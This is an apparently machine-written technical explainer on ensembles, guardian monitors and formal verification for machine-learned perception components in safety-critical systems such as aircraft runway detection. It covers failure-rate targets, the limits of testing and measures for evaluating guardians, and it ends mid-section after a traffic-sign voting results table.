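# Ensembles, guardian models and formal verification as safeguards for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

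## What the three safeguards do and where each acts

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or harm the environment, such as a flight controller, car brakes, a ventilator or a reactor shutdown system. Engineers now use machine-learned components in some of these systems, most often neural networks that interpret camera images, because no other method works for many such tasks. For example, nobody knows how to write by hand a program that recognises a pedestrian in an arbitrary photograph.

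The problem with machine-learning components is their error rate. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of researchers notes that an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems in conventional engineering can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is for wrong labels per image and the second is for failures of a whole subsystem. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, and the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it.

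The learned component, here called the *primary model*, will sometimes be wrong, so something around it has to keep its errors from doing harm. An *ensemble* is several models that do the same task; the system averages their outputs, takes a vote or compares them. A *guardian* (many authors write *monitor* or *guard model*) is a separate model or set of rules that checks the primary model's inputs, internal state or outputs and can reject or replace its output. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a given set, and the *specification* is the precise statement of that property and set. Engineers do the proof on their own computers before deployment, while ensembles and guardians run in the deployed system on every input.

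A camera can help an aircraft to land. A neural network draws a box around the runway in each image, and other software then finds the runway's corners inside the box and uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. Errors in the box carry through to this estimate, which becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible, as Zouzou, Ducoffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. The task is a convenient example for all three safeguards because researchers at Airbus, Thales, Stanford and elsewhere have published on it, several of them using the same public collection of landing images, LARD.

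### Why a learned component is hard to assure

In conventional safety engineering, engineers write down what a component must do, write code to meet that requirement, and trace the code back to it. A learned component has no such written requirement. The National Academies committee argues that its specification is its set of training examples, which always has gaps because nobody can collect every possible image. In those gaps, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an image between two training images should get an answer between their two answers. This assumption often holds, but it is not guaranteed.

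Training also tends to push the errors towards the rare cases. The algorithm lowers the average error over all the examples, so a slightly better result on common situations can outweigh a much worse one on unusual situations. For a runway detector, the unusual situations might be a short strip with worn markings or a low sun behind the far end, which are roughly the approaches where a pilot would most want help. A network can also give the right answer for a bad reason. The committee mentions a classifier that relied on the snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

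The network's own confidence score often doesn't reveal these cases, because a network can return a wrong answer with a high score. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) counts this overconfidence among the basic obstacles.

Safety engineers usually respond to such limits by restricting the component to its *operating domain*, the set of conditions under which the designers meant it to function, such as weather, place and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a runway detector: the runway has distinctive markings; the aircraft is inside the normal approach cone of exactly one runway, a cone that begins three nautical miles out; the whole runway is in view; and it is clear daylight with no fog or rain.

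The conditions are easier to write down than to meet or check. When Dario and colleagues compared LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images with the approach cone alone, only 7,868, about 64 percent, lay inside it. In use, the system must also check continuously whether the conditions still hold. Satellite navigation can supply the aircraft's position, but fog is harder to check because judging it from a camera takes a vision model, quite possibly a learned one. The National Academies committee warns that such a detector makes errors of its own, so a system can leave its operating domain without any alarm. Dario and colleagues' domain check covered only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the dataset has no weather data.

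*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training data cover part of the operating domain too thinly or come from a simulator. It can also arise because cases that were rare in training become common, as when a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. The runway detector is clearly exposed to shift because Dario and colleagues trained it on synthetic pictures from Google Earth Studio, which differ from real camera pictures in lens effects, noise and haze. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a model can handle unfamiliar data correctly and fail on data much like its training set, so an alarm for unfamiliar images is at best an indirect warning of wrong answers.

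An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered on purpose to make the model fail, often by a change too small for a person to notice. In an example the National Academies committee reproduces, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a school bus leads AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label it an ostrich. The attacker doesn't need access to the computer. Ferreira and colleagues describe an attacker painting black lines on a road so that a car's vision model takes them for a lane. Adversarial inputs differ from ordinary distribution shift because an attacker can deliberately search for the inputs that a safeguard handles worst.

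### The safeguards at the runway

Suppose the aircraft carries three runway detectors that different teams built from different data. If one detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway and the other two agree on the correct location, a majority vote keeps the error out of the position estimate. With only two detectors there would be no majority, but their disagreement would still be a warning. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an airport sign reader that uses two dissimilar networks to reach level C of aviation's design assurance scale, which sets how rigorous the development must be. An earlier version had met only the less strict level D.

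An ensemble misses the errors that its members share. If cloud covers the near end of the runway, or if none of the teams had training images with half-erased markings, all three detectors may draw much the same wrong box, which would then win the vote. An ensemble also needs more computing power than a single network. The corner-finding networks tested in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) run at 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. Running three of them one after another on the same machine would reduce that to 10 to 20, which may still be enough for a landing.

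A guardian can check a network without repeating its task. It can check the image before the network processes it (for example, whether the picture is far too bright or the aircraft is outside the approach cone), compare the network's internal values with those from earlier correct detections, or test the output. The health monitor in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tests the output by checking whether the confidence is high enough, whether the runway is the expected one, and whether the corners are geometrically consistent.

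Valentin and colleagues turned the question about geometry into a statistical test, adapted from the checks that satellite-navigation receivers run on their own signals. The network estimates the position of each runway corner in the image and the uncertainty of that position. The software then computes the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, projects the known corners of the real runway back into the image from there, and measures how far apart the two sets are relative to the stated uncertainty. In one of their examples, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No physically plausible aircraft position fits such corners, so the mismatch is large and the test rejects the output. The test can miss an error that all the corners share, because if they shift together in a way that matches a different aircraft position, that wrong position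 fits them perfectly.

A *miss* occurs when a guardian lets a wrong output through, and a *false alarm* when it rejects a correct one. Most guardians compare some score with a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other. Dario and colleagues ran three guardians in a row, which together stopped about half of their detector's errors but also rejected correct outputs for 31 percent of all images.

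The harm from a false alarm depends on the *fallback*, which is what the system does after a safeguard rejects an output. A simpler controller or a human can take over, or the system can refuse to answer or bring itself to a safe stop. In the landing system of *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, the camera works alongside satellite navigation and the instrument landing system, a set of radio beams that guide approaching aircraft. If a camera estimate is rejected, the aircraft could therefore still have two other sources of guidance. The National Academies committee suggests that a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. An aircraft cannot stop and look again, but it can break off the approach. Ensembles also need a fallback for images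 on which the members disagree and no majority forms, because otherwise the safeguard can only raise an alarm.

Formal verification deals with inputs before they occur, including ones nobody has tested. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) start from one landing image in which the runway's position is known. They let every pixel vary within a small range, or let the brightness or contrast of the whole image change slightly, and check whether the detector's best box still overlaps the true one for every image these changes allow. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and in their evaluation it must be at least 0.5. A successful proof covers all the permitted images, which are too many to run through the network one at a time. If a permitted change in brightness could move the box off the runway, no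 valid proof can exist for that image, which gives engineers a reason to look for the fault before the first flight.

A proof covers only the inputs in the set being verified. For the runway case, Cohen and colleagues used a small network and 40 synthetic images of a single airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather. A proof about the surroundings of those images does not extend to other images of Reykjavík, other airports or fog. Fog is particularly hard to cover because a change of weather often cannot be described as a set of simple changes to pixels. The National Academies committee makes the same point about real-world distribution shift in general, and adds that current verification methods are orders of magnitude short of handling the perception models now in use.

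Verification also needs a property that can be stated mathematically, and there is no agreed way to define "there is a runway in this picture" in terms of pixel values. Cohen and colleagues get around this by taking images with a known answer and proving that the answer stays roughly right when the image changes slightly. Verifying a whole landing is harder. Proving that an aircraft guided by a camera stays on a safe path requires a mathematical model of what the camera will show from each position, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, identify the lack of such models as a central obstacle. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) design a position estimator around the geometry of perspective cameras. This geometry, unlike the look of a wet runway at dusk, has exact equations,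 which allow them to certify bounds on the estimator's error.

### Origins

All three ideas are older than their use on neural networks. The ensemble descends from redundant hardware, in which engineers install three copies of a computer or sensor and take the majority result. This works well when parts wear out at different times. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis applied the idea to software as N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system compares the results. They conjectured that separate teams would seldom make identical mistakes, but an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson contradicted this assumption of independence in 1986. The guardian comes from the safety monitor of classical control, which Ferreira and colleagues note is also called a safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag or emergency layer. Such a monitor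 is kept simple to make it reliable. It might compare a robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Traditional monitors are often designed on the assumption that their measurements are correct, which no longer holds when the measurements come from the learned component being checked. Program proof dates from the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to reason mathematically about whether a program does what a written specification says it should. Proofs about neural networks came much later. The early example that the National Academies committee cites is Reluplex, a solver from 2017, and its users still had to supply the specification.

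## Set the failure-rate target and choose the measures

Engineers need a target failure rate before they choose a safeguard, because the target determines whether the safeguard is good enough. They get it from a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could cause harm and rates the severity and likelihood of each. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, stays below the level that society accepts. No formula gives that level, and the committee notes that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military use.

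### From a hazard to a number

The reference for large passenger aircraft in the United States is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers on showing compliance with its safety rule. It sets a maximum rate for each class of failure. A "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people, can occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill a small number of people, can occur about once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which causes multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft, can occur about once in a billion hours. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable.

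The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. The British authorities wanted all catastrophic failures together to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would then have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure of a given kind. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they don't consider the requirement unreasonable.

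To turn the aircraft's failure budget into a target for one component, engineers also need the *exposure*, which is how often a situation arises where that component's failure would do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong position from the runway detector's camera would be catastrophic only when satellite navigation and the instrument landing system are both unavailable, which happens on one landing in 1,000. A two-hour flight has a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for this failure. Dividing by the exposure of 10⁻³ gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the camera system may fail on one in 500,000 of those landings. This division assumes that camera errors are no more common on those landings than on others, which would be false if a storm both disrupted the radio beams and blurred the picture.

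The unit of the failure-rate target matters as much as the number. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a rate per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure per demand for one that acts only when needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. A neural network may also need a rate per input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start with a limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in that time, so the limit per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. This calculation treats any single wrong output as a system failure. A runway detector could usually be allowed a higher rate per input, because other software can compensate for one wrong bounding box among the 30 it receives each second, though not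 for an error that lasts the whole approach.

Industrial engineers mostly work from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Car makers use ISO 26262, which is derived from it. They rate a hazard's severity, its exposure and how well a driver could control the situation, and use these ratings to assign a level from A to D. Some systems have stricter targets. The two reactor figures below come from *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their 1993 paper. The train figure comes from the 1993 paper.

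| Field | Requirement | Highest allowed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners (FAA) | major / hazardous / catastrophic | 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| Industry, continuous use (IEC 61508) | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Industry, on standby (IEC 61508) | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 10⁻¹ / 10⁻² / 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁴ per demand |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | level D, random hardware faults | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
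| Reactor protection | Sizewell B / UK EPR | 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁹ per demand |
| Urban trains | safety-critical processor | 10⁻¹² per hour |

The car figure covers random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, and ISO 26262 sets no equivalent rate for software errors. If the hardware works but the network overlooks a pedestrian, the failure falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but meet situations they can't handle. ISO 21448 sets no universal rate, so the developer has to propose and defend a target.

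Aviation has a similar gap. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing requirements and checking the design against them, with more rigour for more severe failures. The airport sign reader with two dissimilar networks was meant to meet Level C, the level for major failures. Developers meet this level by showing that they followed the process, without having to measure the software's failure rate.

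### What testing can show

Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, that happens when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure the bound is about 3/n.

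To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A claim of at most one failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion hours of testing, or 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still take 340 years. These figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test for one in 10,000 grows to about 47,000 trials.

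The rule applies to neural networks too. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that a classifier's error rate, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use, is the same quantity as IEC 61508's probability of failure on demand. But the test inputs have to follow the same distribution as the inputs in use, and the trials have to be independent. A 90-second approach filmed at 30 images a second yields 2,700 images of one runway in one kind of light, which is closer to a single trial than to 2,700. Retraining the network also resets the count of trials to zero, because it can change the output for any input.

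Butler and Finelli of NASA made the classic argument that testing cannot show that a system meets aviation's failure-rate targets. For a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten it to 114 years. They then considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate as they remove faults. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the target, but finding the last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000 years. They found testing feasible only for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of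 a second, the expected wait is 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, which is far too often for this to work.

Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that debugging slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure when the 40th failure occurred, and 70 times when the 130th did. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software, so society could accept limited confidence, set a looser target, or not deploy the system.

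Computers have become much faster since then, and a laboratory can now run a component through enormous numbers of simulated cases. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept this but argue that the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether an output was right, can be trusted. This is a serious problem for a vision model, because somebody has to supply the correct answer for each image. If one label in a thousand is wrong, label errors are a thousand times more frequent than the failures allowed by a target of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can support. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

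### Bringing in prior evidence

The 3/n rule leaves out anything the assessor knew before the test, which may include evidence of a careful design process, proofs about part of the code, or years of service by a similar product. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An assessor who counts the earlier evidence needs a way to avoid giving it too much weight.

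An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could justify a complete curve of this kind. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers at City, University of London helped to develop, needs much less. The assessor commits to one statement, for example being 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p is the rate to be claimed, the confidence in p after n failure-free trials is at least

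θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ at 90 percent and ε at one in 100,000, the assessor reaches 95 percent confidence in a rate of one in 10,000 after about 8,300 trials, compared with 30,000 without the prior evidence. With θ at only 50 percent, the requirement is about 33,000 trials, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed. With θ at 95 percent, no test is needed because the assessor already has the required confidence. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, someone who is 90 percent sure that the true rate is ten times lower still needs about 95,000 years of testing, so almost all the confidence has to come from the prior.

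So a lot depends on whether the prior is any good. Littlewood and Strigini note that good development practice is stronger evidence that a program has no faults than that it has any particular failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues think this argument doesn't work for neural networks, because their failures are too easy to find for anyone to believe that one is perfect. It may still work for a guardian that consists of a few simple rules. There is reason for caution even with conventional systems. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) starts from the observation that expensive analyses claiming accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

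Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* raises the possibility that software may not need such a low failure rate if something else catches its errors. For a learned component, this is the only realistic hope, and it requires a way to measure how many errors the guardian catches and what else it rejects.

### Four measures for a guardian

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that compare a model with its guardian, the model alone, and an imaginary perfect model. Let S be a score for how safe the consequences of an output are, and M a score for how well the system gets on with its job. Averaged over all inputs,

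- safety gain = S(model with guardian) − S(model alone)
- residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with guardian)
- availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with guardian)

In the simplest scoring, S is 0 when a wrong output gets through and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 when the guardian rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. The measures then become shares of all inputs. On a test set of n inputs with known answers, let a be the number of wrong outputs the guardian rejects, b the wrong outputs it accepts, c the correct outputs it rejects and d the correct outputs it accepts. Then

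- safety gain = a/n
- residual hazard = b/n
- availability cost = c/n
- error rate among accepted outputs = b/(b + d)

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the primary model's error rate, so under this scoring a guardian can only move errors from one to the other. The error rate among accepted outputs, a measure taken from research on models that may decline to answer, shows how far the rest of the system can rely on an accepted output.

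In an invented example, the primary model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs. The guardian rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so it accepts 865 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. The table compares this guardian with three that require no skill.

| Guardian | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 5.0% |
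| The example | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 1.2% |
| Rejects 13.5% at random | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.128 | 5.0% |
| Rejects everything | 0.050 | 0 | 0.950 | undefined |

A guardian that rejects everything has a residual hazard of zero, but the fallback then runs the system all the time and the primary model contributes nothing. Bensalem and colleagues mention this extreme case as one in which the network is safe but performs badly. Residual hazard therefore means little without a measure of lost availability.

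Random rejection is a less obvious but more useful comparison. The example guardian rejects 135 outputs in total. A guardian that rejected 135 at random would catch about seven errors (5 percent of 135), reducing the residual hazard from 0.050 to 0.043 without using any information about the input. The error rate among accepted outputs would stay at 5 percent. If the primary model's error rate is e and the guardian rejects a share r of all inputs, random rejection gives a safety gain of r × e. A guardian should exceed this baseline, and the example guardian's safety gain is about six times as large.

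Published guardians don't always beat random rejection. Guerin and colleagues tested two simple ones on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, with the brightness of some pictures altered. One guardian, which used the network's own internal features, had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. These figures imply that it rejected 22.8 percent of the images and that the network was wrong on 32.5 percent. Random rejection at that rate would also have given a safety gain of 0.074. The other guardian used features from a separately trained network. It rejected almost half of all images for a safety gain of 0.184, and random rejection at the same rate would have given 0.158. The experiment was meant to demonstrate the measures rather than to produce good guardians, but a reader who saw only the safety gains could easily have missed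 how little the guardians improved on random rejection.

The measures also have to meet the target. If the system may fail on at most one demand in 10,000 and every accepted error does harm, the example's residual hazard of 0.010 is a hundred times too high. The 0.010 is also an estimate, since ten accepted errors in 1,000 inputs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing a residual hazard below one in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 independent inputs with no accepted errors. Combining several layers reduces the rate less if they fail on the same inputs.

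### Why accuracy and AUROC do not answer the question

A guardian's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it makes the right decision, (a + d)/n. The example guardian's accuracy is 89.5 percent. A guardian that never rejects anything catches no errors, yet its accuracy is 95 percent because the primary model is right that often. The rarer the primary model's errors, the higher this second guardian's accuracy.

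Research papers most often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the guardian gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed guardian runs at only one, usually one with few false alarms.

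Guardians with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of errors, as two hypothetical examples show. Guardian A scores 60 percent of the wrong outputs higher than any correct output, and scores the remaining wrong outputs no differently from correct ones. Guardian B mixes all the wrong outputs evenly among the highest-scoring 40 percent of correct ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. If the system can tolerate rejecting only 1 percent of correct outputs, A catches about 60 percent of the errors and B catches 2.5 percent. If it can tolerate rejecting 40 percent, A catches 76 percent and B catches all of them. The AUROC also stays the same whether the primary model is wrong on one input in twenty or one in a million, so it does not measure the residual hazard.

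Simple counts of right and wrong treat all errors alike, even though some matter more than others. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 20 speed limit in place of a 30 matters less than reading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit. The National Academies committee would set an error target for each scenario, much lower where the harm is worse, and check each scenario separately.

The count can also mislead because each output covers only a moment of a longer task. In a driving simulation, Guerin and colleagues added a guardian to a pedestrian detector that controlled emergency braking. It did well when scored frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. They then scored the same 53 drives by accidents and by time spent moving. Without the guardian, about 15 percent of the drives would have ended in an accident. The guardian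 prevented half of those accidents, but the availability cost rose to 0.80 because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

In another of their tests, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing zone. The guardian caught 80 percent of the unsafe zones. But when it rejected a safe zone, there was sometimes no other, and the drone then stopped its motors and descended by parachute wherever it was. When the test was scored by where the drone actually landed, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. On some images, the guardian made the landing more dangerous.

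## Build an ensemble: members, sources of difference and voting rule

An ensemble's vote cannot correct an error that all its members share, so the engineer has to make the members differ and then choose a rule that turns their outputs into one answer or a rejection.

### How to make the members differ

The easiest source of difference is chance, because a team that can train one network only has to run the training again. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. A group of such networks is called a *deep ensemble*, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017. All members have the same architecture and learn from the whole training set.

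Engineers can also give the members different data. In *bagging*, they train each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63 percent of the distinct training examples. In *boosting*, they train the members one after another, with more emphasis on the examples that earlier members got wrong. A drawback of bagging is that a member's sample may contain few or no examples of a rare but important condition, such as half-erased runway markings.

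Giving the members different architectures is a larger change. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. For each combination of detectors, they measured *coverage*, the share of objects that at least one detector handled correctly, counting false detections as objects too. Pairs from the YOLO family covered about 85 percent, while FCOS and SSD, which have unrelated designs, covered 93 percent. Unrelated designs don't guarantee higher coverage, though, since SSD paired with one of the YOLO detectors covered only 84 percent.

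Members can also use different sensors. For a self-driving car, *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes separate modules for cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), so that one blinded camera cannot disable all of them. The paper reports no measurements, but the reasoning is familiar from aviation. Several sensors of the same kind help less, because the same fog can obscure every camera.

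The option that requires the fewest resources uses a single network to process several altered copies of the same image, for example one slightly brighter and one shifted by a few pixels. If the answer changes between copies, it depended on an accidental detail. But a network trained without examples of half-erased markings will probably misread all the copies in the same way.

Five to ten members are usually enough for a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors tried 5 to 15. As *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) recounts, five already improved significantly on a single network, and going beyond ten added little. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) drew 100 random ensembles of each size from a pool of 20 networks that classify sleep stages, and the gains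 again tailed off after about ten members.

### Voting and rejection rules

In a *majority vote*, each member names one class, and the class with more than half the votes wins. If three members name three different classes, there is no winner. In a *weighted vote*, the votes of more reliable members count for more. *Soft voting* averages the members' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest average. The average can also be weighted. Soft voting takes each member's confidence into account, which is useful if the probabilities match how often the member is right, but an overconfident member can outweigh two less confident members that are correct.

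Under *unanimity with rejection*, the system accepts an answer only if all members give it, and otherwise goes to the fallback. If three classifiers are each right on 95 percent of inputs and no two are ever wrong on the same input, one of them is wrong on 15 percent of inputs. The unanimity rule rejects all of these, while a majority vote would answer them all correctly. Unanimity is worth this loss of availability only when two members may make the same mistake, which they often do in practice.

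The choice of voting rule should also reflect how much harm each kind of error would cause. deVadoss and Artzt describe a car in which four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. They present this as the system working properly, which it is if the four are right. If the fifth is right, the car hits someone, whereas braking for a plastic bag usually delays the car by only a few seconds. A designer could reasonably let a single vote for "person" slow the car down and accept more false alarms.

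The proposed voting rule comes from distributed computing, where 3f + 1 computers can reach a correct agreement even if f of them fail in arbitrary ways. Tolerating one faulty module takes four modules, three of which must agree. The guarantee holds as long as no more than f modules are wrong at once, but nothing ensures this for neural networks that learned from similar data.

### A worked example

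Suppose three networks look at a 30 km/h sign and give these invented probabilities:

| | Limit 30 | Limit 80 | Stop | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Network B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Network C | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.19 |

B and C both output 80, so majority voting gives 80, which is wrong and dangerous. Averaging gives 30 because A is so confident. If A had been equally confident in a wrong answer, averaging would have been the worse rule.

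The last column measures uncertainty. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1.58 bits when three classes are equally likely. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, sets out the standard way to split an ensemble's entropy:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the average
- shared uncertainty = average of the members' entropies
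- disagreement = total − shared

Here the total is 1.19, the shared part is (0.27 + 1.14 + 1.23)/3 = 0.88, and the disagreement is 0.31. Disagreement is usually attributed to a lack of training data for such images, and shared uncertainty to the image itself.

Now suppose mud covers half the sign and each of the three networks gives 0.52, 0.44 and 0.04. The total uncertainty is 1.20, almost the same as before, but the disagreement is zero. More training would not help much with this image, but a second picture from closer up might.

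In the third case, a scratch makes the 3 look like an 8. The networks assign probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98 to the 80 limit, and 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 to the 30 limit. The average for 80 is 0.97, the total uncertainty is 0.22 and the disagreement is 0.003. The vote is unanimous, and all the voting rules above would accept this answer. A threshold low enough to reject it would also reject many correct answers that look just as certain.

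### Matching boxes in object detection

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector returns a list of boxes, and the list's length can vary between detectors. Before any vote, the software has to match the boxes that mark the same object. The procedure that Nagao and Machida used pools all the boxes and groups those that have the same class and overlap by at least 0.5, on the measure that Cohen and colleagues used for runway boxes. Depending on the voting rule, it then keeps a group if any detector contributed to it (*affirmative*), if at least half did (*consensus*), or only if all did (*unanimous*).

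Nagao and Machida scored the results by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that rises when objects are found and falls with false boxes. The first detector scored 0.522 alone. Adding three others and using consensus raised the score to 0.609. RetinaNet, the best of the four, scored 0.588 alone and is the fairer comparison. Adding a fifth detector, the weakest, lowered the consensus score to 0.559. Under the unanimous rule, the ensemble did no better than the first detector alone at any size from two to five. Nagao and Machida also tried all 35 combinations of three detectors from their seven, and the best scored 0.593, barely above RetinaNet alone.

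Coverage kept rising, from 81 percent with one detector to 96 percent with five. With five, at least one detector was right about nearly every object, but the voting rules did not identify which one. FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest coverage, scored 0.551 together under the affirmative rule, lower than the 0.570 FCOS scored alone.

Adding cameras lowered the consensus score from 0.522 to 0.374 when five cameras were mounted 30 centimetres apart and one detector processed all the images. The test counted objects as seen from the centre camera, but in the side cameras' images those objects appear in a different place or are hidden behind something else. An ensemble of cameras would at least have to convert all bounding boxes to one viewpoint before voting. All these results come from one simulated town.

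### Measured gains in classification and control

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) to recognize German traffic signs. They rated every possible confusion between signs by its danger, counting those that could cause a serious accident as severe. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its risk score, in which a severe error counted ten times as much as a minor one. They computed the weights on half of the standard test set and measured the results on the other half, 6,315 images.

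| | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Average of probabilities | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted average | 98.40% | 11 |

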